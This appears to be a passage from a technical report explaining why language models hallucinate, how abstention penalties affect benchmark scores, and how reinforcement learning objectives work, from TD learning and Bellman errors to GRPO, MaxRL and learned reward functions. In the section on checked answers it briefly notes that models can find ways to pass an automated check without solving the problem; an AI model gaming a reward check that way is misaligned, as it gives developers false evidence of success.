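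Small-scale experiments support the relationship. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested a 2024 version of the theorem with simple word-sequence models and with facts placed in language models' prompts. They varied the share of facts seen once, then held it constant and changed the calibration by giving some training examples extra weight. They report that the results agree with the theory. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) stresses that the 2024 theory is limited to arbitrary facts, as distinct from systematic ones that follow from underlying rules. For example, a model can work out a sum it has never seen.

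Facts that appear only once in the training text can't explain every hallucination. Researchers mention their publications on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few titles should appear only once, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network represents such facts poorly. They explain failures at counting letters the same way, since a model reads tokens instead of letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from the efficient use of limited storage, a cause that could also affect facts that appear often.

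### Accuracy rewards guessing

Later training reduces hallucination without eliminating it. Kalai and colleagues partly blame benchmarks that are scored by accuracy. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

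One example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models received the questions first unchanged and then with an instruction to always answer.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, always answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
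| GPT-5-mini, always answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answers nearly everything and is slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy came from declining to guess. Its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so most of the guesses it had withheld would have been wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the same pattern from an earlier run.

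Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns 0, the spam filter's threshold formula applies again, so answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. They want the penalty stated because the harm of an error depends on the context. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can hold.

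They tested the incentive on four models with a simple check against hallucination. Each model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told always to answer | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
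| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Adding the check lowers every model's score on ordinary accuracy but raises it when errors carry a stated penalty. Most of this reversal comes from penalising errors, whether or not the model is told about the penalty. With an unstated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses a different check, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

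The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can penalise a useful technique, but not how much hallucination results. A benchmark is a metric that affects a model only through developers' choices of data, methods and versions to release. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument applies more directly when developers use right-or-wrong marking as the training reward, as they often do for questions with checkable answers.

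Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but objects that such caution would harm the user experience. This objection seems stronger against making a product cautious by default than against changing benchmarks, since a benchmark with stated penalties can test guessing and caution separately. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

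### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal assumes that a model can adjust to the penalty stated in its instructions. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Other researchers found almost no adjustment. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found similarly little adjustment in ten models, including GPT-5-mini. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, was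 −0.54. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using the model's stated confidence in each answer, the score rose to −0.09, still below the 0 it would have scored by never answering. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model's decisions to answer didn't reflect.

The wording of the instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues told the models the threshold, whereas the other two teams stated a penalty, from which a model has to work out the threshold. Wording can't explain all of it, because Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties in a small test and saw similar performance. But wording clearly has large effects. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstention in Gemma 3 27B until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of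 the 20 paraphrases the researchers tried, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the wording from that of the threshold, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. Someone who looked only at the 91% might have thought the models were obeying the rule.

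Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. These were small models answering short factual questions, and larger ones may do better.

Applying the threshold outside the model works better in some conditions. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was right, corrected the estimates against known answers, and let through only answers whose corrected estimates were above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. But when Moon derived the correction from one set of questions and applied it to another, the results at a threshold of 75% could be worse than never answering.

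Developers can also put the penalty into the training objective. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong one. Raising L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%, but right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. The model trained with L = 0 is clearly better if errors carry no penalty, but if each error loses 10 points, it scores about −0.25 per question, compared with about 0.35 for the model trained with L = 10. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from varying the reward for abstaining.

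Too large a penalty can make a model useless. With a penalty of 20, a smaller model abstained on every logic puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the models they had trained separately for each penalty.

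## Reinforcement learning: reward, value and the temporal-difference error

Classifiers and language models learn from examples that include a recorded answer, while reinforcement learning needs only a number for how well the program did. A designer can give a chess program 1 point for winning a game without knowing the best move in each position. But the program may make forty moves before it gets that point, and training has to divide the credit among them.

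### Return and value

A system that acts, often called an agent, passes through a series of situations, or states. In each state s, its policy chooses an action, and the environment produces a reward r and a next state s′. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps later counts as only 0.35. Designers choose γ, and their choice affects which behaviour is best. With γ at 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 is better than a reward of 2 in ten steps, which is worth only 0.70. With γ at 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.81 and is the better choice.

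The objective in reinforcement learning is the expected return, which is the return averaged over the possible random outcomes. The true value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. A value function estimates this value, and in large problems it is usually a neural network. Many methods estimate the value of each action in each state, written Q(s, a), so that the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate.

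The return from a state is the next reward plus γ times the return from the state after it. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E is the average over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. When γ is below 1, the true values are the only ones that satisfy this equation in every state.

### Learning values in a two-state chain

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the Bellman equation to correct the estimates after each step. The TD error is

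δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and the update is V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ, where η is the step size. The quantity r + γV(s′) is the target, and the update moves the estimate part of the way towards it.

Suppose an agent always goes from state A to state B and then to the end. It gets no reward for leaving A and a reward of 1 for leaving B. With γ at 0.9, the true values are 1 for B and 0.9 for A. The step size is 0.5, both estimates start at 0, and the end always has a value of 0.

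| Episode | Target for A | V(A) afterwards | Target for B | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.619 | 1 | 0.938 |

In the first episode, the agent leaves A while V(B) is still 0, so A's target is 0 and V(A) doesn't change. In the second, V(B) is 0.5, so A's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. By the third, the target has risen to 0.675. The target changed because the estimate of B changed. The reward for each step stayed the same, so the moving target doesn't by itself make the objective a learned one.

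Monte Carlo estimation instead waits until the episode ends, then moves V(A) towards the return that followed. That return is 0.9 every time, so V(A) would reach 0.45 after one episode and 0.675 after two. Monte Carlo estimation is faster here because nothing in the chain is random. In longer tasks, the return adds up many random rewards and can vary widely between episodes. TD learning is then often much more efficient, as Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. Other methods combine the two, using the actual rewards for several steps and an estimate for the rest.

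### Why the TD update isn't a gradient

The TD update looks like gradient descent on ½δ², half the squared TD error. For a value function with parameters w, it is

w ← w + ηδ∇V(s),

where ∇V(s) is the gradient of the estimate for s. But the target also contains an estimate, V(s′), which depends on the same parameters. A true gradient step on ½δ² would be

w ← w + ηδ(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)).

TD learning leaves out the last term and treats the target as a constant, so researchers call its update a semi-gradient.

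The missing term makes a difference in the second episode of the chain. When the agent leaves A, V(A) is 0, V(B) is 0.5 and δ is 0.45. TD learning raises V(A) by 0.225 and leaves V(B) unchanged. A true gradient step would also lower V(B) by 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.20. This would bring the two estimates closer to agreement, but it would make V(B) less accurate, because V(B) was already too low.

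Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, note that the TD update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. The chain shows why. If the update were the gradient of a smooth function of V(A) and V(B), the effect of V(B) on the slope along V(A) would equal the effect of V(A) on the slope along V(B). The TD update changes V(A) in proportion to 0.9V(B) − V(A), and V(B) in proportion to 1 − V(B). Raising V(B) by 1 changes the first expression by 0.9, but raising V(A) doesn't change the second, so no such function exists. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, mention special cases where the update is a gradient. If each state has its own estimate, one such case is a process that moves between any two states equally often in both directions.

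Using the true gradient causes a different problem when the environment is random. Suppose state S leads to X or Y with equal probability, X then gives a reward of 2, Y gives a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. The true values are 1 for S, 2 for X and 0 for Y. Even with these values, the TD error on leaving S is 1 or −1, so its square averages 1. Minimising the average squared TD error over all steps gives estimates of 1.5 for X and 0.5 for Y, because moving these two estimates closer together reduces the errors at S.

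The Bellman error is the gap between V(s) and the average target for s, and it is zero at the true values. Estimating the gradient of its square without bias requires two independent next states from the same starting state. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem. A simulator can supply the second sample, but a robot usually can't go back and repeat a step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes the related point that the squared Bellman error can't be determined from recorded data without further assumptions.

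### Divergence and target networks

TD learning converges to the true values under standard conditions if each state has its own estimate, but the estimates can grow without limit when states share parameters. This can happen with a single parameter. Suppose two successive states have estimated values w and 2w, and every reward is 0, so that w = 0 is exactly right. With γ at 0.9, the TD error for the transition between them is 1.8w − w = 0.8w. With a step size of 0.1, the update multiplies w by 1.08. If training uses only this transition, a hundred updates turn w = 1 into about 2,200.

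Training on whole episodes prevents this. On the move from the second state to the end, the TD error is −2w and the update multiplies w by 0.6, so w shrinks by about a third over a whole episode. The problem arose because the data included moves into the second state but none out of it, which no policy would produce by itself.

This danger is generally called the deadly triad. Murphy lists its components as function approximation (states share parameters), bootstrapping (targets contain the system's own estimates) and off-policy learning (the data come from a different policy). Baird's counterexample, the classic case, has seven states, eight parameters and no rewards. Setting every parameter to 0 gives the right values, but TD learning on off-policy data drives the parameters to infinity. Learning can also fail to converge without diverging to infinity. Le Lan and colleagues describe three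 states in a loop whose values a model has to represent with two learned features, which rotate indefinitely.

Designers often make training more stable with a target network, a frozen copy of the value network that they use to compute V(s′) in the target. Target networks became standard after a 2015 system, the deep Q-network, used one in learning to outperform people at various Atari games. Until the designers refresh the copy, the target for a given step is fixed and each update is a true gradient step on an ordinary squared error. Some systems refresh the copy at intervals, while others blend in a little of the current network at every step. If the agent in the chain refreshed its copy every ten episodes, A's target would stay at 0 for the first ten and then jump to about 0.9.

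Lee and He proved convergence results for several kinds of target update, assuming a linear value function and data from the policy under evaluation. In their simulations, the target-based methods started more slowly than ordinary TD learning but ended with smaller and less variable errors. But target networks don't remove the danger entirely. In the example with w and 2w, training against a frozen copy moves w to 1.8 times the copy's value, so w grows by 80% with every refresh.

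Other remedies change the objective or the network. Gradient TD methods construct an objective that has a proper gradient and whose minimum is a good value function. Murphy also reports a 2024 proof that TD learning with neural networks can converge when trained on off-policy data. The proof requires a wide enough network, a limit on the weights of the last layer, and normalisation that limits the size of that layer's inputs.

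### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

People want a value function to have a small value error, which is the gap between its estimate and the true value. They can rarely measure this error because they don't know the true values. The Bellman error is easier to measure, so it is a natural proxy.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman error is a poor proxy for the value error. If Δ(s) is the value error in state s, the Bellman error is Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)], so errors in the same direction largely cancel. Suppose γ is 0.99. If a value function is 50 too high in every state, its Bellman error is only 50 − 49.5 = 0.5. If another is too high or too low by 1 at random in each state, its Bellman error averages 1 in size, which is twice as large even though its value error is fifty times smaller.

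Missing data makes this worse. If the records of the two-state chain contain only the step from A to B, the estimates V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10 have no Bellman error on those records, even though the true values are 0.9 and 1.

To see whether this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues estimated the values of expert policies for five simulated robots. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, reduces the squared Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, computes its targets from a frozen copy. They trained both on data from the expert policy itself and from increasingly noisy versions of it. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with value error as a fraction of the average true value:

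| Training data | Bellman error, direct | Value error, direct | Bellman error, frozen targets | Value error, frozen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the direct method's squared Bellman error is thousands of times smaller than the frozen-target method's, but its value error is six times larger. The frozen-target method had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots. The simulated environments were deterministic, so the double-sampling problem can't explain the difference. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the direct method can lower its loss by adjusting the target as well as the estimate, and that this makes it generalise less well to situations missing from the data.

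Bellman error still gives some information about value error. On data from the expert policy, both methods estimated values fairly well, and among value functions trained by the same method, those with lower Bellman error tended to have lower value error. But the relationship is imprecise. With γ at 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 on such data is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. The frozen-target method's loss was no better as a guide to value error, even though the method produced better estimates.

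Later work found conditions under which the Bellman error does help. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) used it to choose among trained policies using only recorded data. They attributed earlier failures partly to the use of the squared TD error, which includes the randomness of the target. Their method trains a separate model to predict the average target, then measures each value function against that prediction. It selected good policies on tasks ranging from health care to Atari games, while some rival methods did no better than chance on certain tasks.

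The method needs varied data, and its theoretical guarantee is weak. If the rarest combination of state and action makes up 1% of the data and γ is 0.99, the value error could be up to 1,000 times the Bellman error. The practical results are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They don't contradict the results of Fujimoto and colleagues, who had also found the Bellman error informative in restricted settings.

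Missing data remains a problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reproduced it in a small model of capital investment, using 2,000 recorded steps from a near-optimal policy. A low Bellman error on those steps did not give accurate values for choices outside them. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, give a reason to keep working on minimising the Bellman error directly despite this problem. They prove that, with a linear value function, suitable gradient-based methods approach a stationary point, whereas the usual iterative methods may not converge. They acknowledge that direct minimisation is often less efficient in practice.

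### Reward sets the task and the TD loss trains a predictor

The reward defines how designers score the agent, and the temporal-difference (TD) loss trains a predictor of that score. Changing the reward can change which policy is best, whereas changing the TD loss, its step size or its target network can affect only whether and how soon the agent finds the best policy.

Suppose the agent in state A can also take an exit that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Going on to B is worth 0.9, so it is the better choice. But after two episodes on the path to B, the estimate for going on is only 0.225. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate would now choose the exit if it knew the exit's reward, and it would never gather the data to correct its mistake. This is why many agents sometimes act at random. If the designers raised the exit's reward to 1, the exit would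 become the right choice, regardless of the agent's estimates.

An agent can have a low TD loss and still perform badly. If a policy never earns reward and the value function gives 0 everywhere, the TD error is 0 at every step. When an agent finds a better strategy, its TD loss may rise for a while, because it reaches situations that its value function does not yet predict accurately.

Prediction errors can also systematically mislead the agent. In an example from Murphy, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0. Another leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. After a few tries, some of these further actions will look good by luck. Q-learning is a TD method that uses the highest estimated value of the next state in its target, so it overrates the action that leads to that state. A standard remedy is to train two sets of estimates, using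 one to pick the action and the other to evaluate it. The reward stays the same throughout. People who give feedback can blur the distinction between reward and value, for example by scoring an action on what they expect it to lead to.

### Raising the probability of rewarded outputs

Value estimates aren't essential. Policy-gradient methods try out actions or outputs and raise the probability of those that earned a reward. If the policy gives output y a probability of π(y), and y earns a reward of R(y), the expected reward is Σ π(y)R(y). The slope of π(y) equals π(y) times the slope of ln π(y), so

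∇ Σ π(y)R(y) = Σ π(y)R(y)∇ln π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so one can estimate it by sampling. The REINFORCE method draws some outputs, multiplies each ∇ln π(y) by the reward that y earned, and averages the results. Unlike the TD update, it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of an objective, the expected reward.

The method needs only the reward's value, not its slope, so it works for accuracy, which has no usable slope. Suppose the one-weight spam filter from earlier, at w = −0.3, blocks the spam message at random with a probability of 43%. Its expected accuracy on that message is then 0.43 and rises smoothly with w. When the filter blocks the message, the reward is 1 and the slope of ln π is 0.57; when it doesn't, the reward is 0. The reward times the slope therefore averages 0.43 × 0.57, or 0.24.

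Gradient estimates from a few samples are noisy, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.43, blocking the message counts as 0.57 and letting it through as −0.43. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇ln π averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. Many agents use a value function as the baseline and train this predictor alongside the policy. An inaccurate baseline makes learning noisier but doesn't change the objective, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action.

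### Language models and checked answers

Developers use policy gradients to train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. For a mathematics problem, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the known one. For a programming task, the program runs tests on the model's code. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers need a way to recognise a correct result, but they don't need examples of good reasoning.

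In a typical training step, the model attempts the same problem several times. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. A widely used method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so a useless step in a correct solution receives as much credit as the decisive one.

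If all 16 attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can improve it, and pretraining usually makes that possible. The reward also depends only on what the program checks. A flawed argument that happens to end in the right number gets a reward of 1, and models can find other ways to pass the check without solving the problem.

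### Expected reward as an approximation to likelihood

With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward on a problem is the pass rate p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. Standard reinforcement learning raises the average of p over the problems. The logarithmic loss from classification would instead raise the average of ln p, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two are related:

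ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The first term in the expansion of ln p around p = 1, where p is the model's pass rate, is p − 1. This differs from the expected reward only by a constant, so maximising expected reward is a first-order approximation to maximising likelihood. The approximation is good when the model nearly always succeeds. At a pass rate of 90%, for example, ln p is −0.105 and the first term is −0.1. It is poor when the model rarely succeeds, and at a pass rate of 1% the two values are −4.61 and −0.99.

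For a single problem, expected reward and log-likelihood are both highest when the pass rate p is 1. They differ when training has to favour some problems over others. Raising one pass rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 to the expected reward, while raising another from 1% to 2% adds 0.01. The same improvements add 0.18 and 0.69 to the log-likelihood, respectively.

The slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p, so maximum likelihood weights a problem with a 1% pass rate 100 times as heavily as standard reinforcement learning does. In the spam example, dividing the slope of 0.24 by the pass rate of 0.43 gives 0.57, the size of the logarithmic loss's slope. The same factor of 1/p appeared when Wu and colleagues rewrote the pretraining loss as a reward of 1 divided by the token's probability.

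In each term of the series, (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail, so 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, called pass@k, is the probability that at least one succeeds. Maximum likelihood therefore raises a mixture of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with pass@k weighted by 1/k, while standard reinforcement learning raises only pass@1.

The method that Tajwar and colleagues propose, MaxRL, makes a small change to REINFORCE. With N attempts and K successes, REINFORCE adds up ∇ln π over the successful attempts and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, that attempt gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/16. The average result is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. Extra attempts only reduce noise in REINFORCE, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood. (The version used in the experiments also subtracts a baseline,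 and matches the first N − 1 terms.)

The formulas for the average weights give these figures:

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO also favours hard problems, but it gives equally high weight to problems that the model almost always solves. At a 1% pass rate, MaxRL falls well short of maximum likelihood because all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time, and the problem then has no effect on training.

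Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where they could also train on the logarithmic loss directly. They had a network sample a label for each picture and gave it a reward of 1 if the label was right. With so many classes, an untrained network is rarely right, and REINFORCE made little progress even with 1,024 samples per picture. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched the results of training on the logarithmic loss.

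They then trained a small network on a million mazes, with 4 to 128 attempts at each. MaxRL with 4 attempts outperformed RLOO (a version of REINFORCE with a baseline) with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. In another test, they trained a language model with 360 million parameters on the same set of school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30. RLOO and GRPO also greatly reduced the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, a drop that MaxRL mostly avoided.

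The largest experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with a single attempt. With many attempts, it beat both GRPO and the original model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate. This advantage requires a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, which is realistic for formal proofs but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

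These results are good evidence for weighting hard problems more heavily, at least in models of this size, but they don't show that maximum likelihood is always the better objective. If users see one answer per question and all questions matter equally, the average pass rate is what developers want to raise, and MaxRL's advantage is that it may do so more effectively. The weighting also has a likely drawback that the experiments don't isolate. If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a good model will rarely produce it, so when it does, MaxRL will strongly reinforce the error.

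The original method also assumes that every attempt either succeeds or fails. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to graded rewards by maximising the logarithm of the average reward, which divides each reward by that average. Doubling every reward therefore leaves the update unchanged, whereas it would double the update in REINFORCE. *RL2ML* (2026) develops further objectives between expected reward and maximum likelihood for a limited number of attempts.

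## What makes an objective fixed or learned

The rewards described so far came from rules that people wrote, such as a point for winning a game or answering correctly. Designers can also fit a function to data and use its output as the score. Researchers call objectives "fixed" or "learned", but these words can refer to several contrasts. A temporal-difference (TD) target moves throughout training even if the reward never changes. A reward model is learned, because developers fit it to people's judgements of which outputs are better, but it may stay the same while it grades another system.

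Three questions help to separate these cases:

- Did people write the scoring function, or did they fit it to data?
- Does it change while the system trains?
- Do the designers use it to grade the system, or is it part of the trained system?

In this report, a learned objective is a fitted function that designers use to grade another system, whether or not the function changes during training. A fixed objective is one that designers write and keep the same. An objective that designers write but that changes during training is neither. For example, a penalty for a robot's collisions might double halfway through. A mesa-objective is a goal that the trained system itself pursues. It is not a learned objective in this sense because nobody uses it to grade anything.

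| Scoring function | Written or fitted? | Changes during training? | Whose is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | Written | No | The designers' |
| TD target | Written reward, fitted value estimate | Yes | Reward: the designers'. Estimate: the agent's |
| Reward model, frozen before use | Fitted | No | The designers' |
| Reward model, retrained during use | Fitted | Yes | The designers' |
| Discriminator in an adversarial network | Fitted | Yes | The designers' |
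| Language-model judge with a rubric | Written rubric, fitted judge | Only if someone changes the judge or rubric | The designers' |

### Hard cases

Whether an objective is fixed or learned depends on where it came from, and its form can be misleading. The games in *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) took their rewards from random neural networks. An agent lost half a point if its action differed from one network's choice, and a second network added between −0.5 and 0.5 for the resulting state. Gaspard never trained either network, so these rewards were fixed, even though nobody could tell what they favoured by reading the formula. By contrast, one method in Raymond's thesis evolves loss functions as symbolic formulas. People can read these formulas, but the losses are learned because a search guided by data selected them. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since Gaspard also selected among games,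 discarding those in which test agents failed to beat simple action patterns. Raymond also developed losses that adapt as the model trains, so a learned loss may or may not stay the same.

A fixed reward function can give different returns for the same behaviour when another agent is also learning. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained an agent on a navigation task alongside a partner that was also learning. After a short run, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the untrained partner, the two scored 0.12 less than the two untrained agents had. The reward function was the same throughout, and the team's progress came from the partner and from habits that worked only when the two trained agents were together.

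The temporal-difference (TD) target also changes under a fixed reward, but only because the agent's value estimate changes. Correcting an error in that estimate doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return, whereas correcting an error in a reward model can.

Freezing a reward model before use makes its scores comparable over time. If developers keep collecting judgements and refitting it, the same answer might get 0.8 one week and 0.6 the next. A rise in the average score may then reflect a change in the reward model rather than better answers.

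A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces examples such as pictures, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an example came from the real data. The network can't work if the discriminator is frozen. Designers train the discriminator with the logarithmic loss on a mixture of real and generated examples, and train the generator to produce examples that the discriminator gives high probabilities. If half the mixture is real, and an example has probability p in the real data and g in the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it probability p/(p + g).

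Suppose 70% of the real pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, while the generator makes flawless pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. The best discriminator scores cats at 0.7/1.2, or 0.58, and dogs at 0.3/0.8, or 0.38. If the designers froze the discriminator here, the generator would get its highest score by making only cats. Retraining the discriminator would then lower the score for cats to 0.41 and raise the score for dogs to 1. At exactly 70% cats, both score 0.5, and the generator can't raise its score by changing the mix. In practice, designers alternate small updates to the two networks, which can still swing back and forth. Although the discriminator trains in the same run as the generator, it is part of the objective the designers set because it is there to score the generator's pictures.

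A language-model judge with a written rubric combines fixed and learned objectives. Suppose the rubric requires fewer than 100 words and a polite tone. A program can count the words, so that part could be a fixed objective. Judging politeness depends on what the model learned in training, and two judges with the same rubric may score the same response differently. The judge as a whole is therefore a learned objective, although its developers may have trained it for other purposes.

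*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) notes that some language models produce and evaluate their own training signals. The same network can then be both the grader and the system being trained. Its scores count as an objective only because the designers use them to update the network. The objective stays fixed if the designers grade with a frozen copy of the network, but changes at every step if they grade with the current one.

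### DiscoRL: learning the update rule

Designers can also have a system learn the rule that turns experience into updates, as Google DeepMind did with DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*). An earlier method, presented in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), learned its rule from toy environments alone and achieved what its developers call non-trivial performance on Atari games. DiscoRL learned its rule directly from the harder games.

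The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent plays a game and outputs probabilities for its actions, estimates of their values, and extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a stretch of these outputs along with the rewards and a signal marking the end of each episode. It produces targets for the action probabilities and the extra predictions, and gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards them. The loss measures the distance between the outputs and the targets, mostly as a KL divergence. The meta-network starts out random, so the agent's first updates are random too.

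The outer loop improves the meta-network, which is shared by many agents, each in its own environment. After a series of updates to the agents, the system estimates how well they perform and computes a meta-gradient, the slope of their expected return with respect to the meta-network's parameters. By the chain rule, this is the effect of those parameters on the agent's weights multiplied by the effect of the weights on the return.

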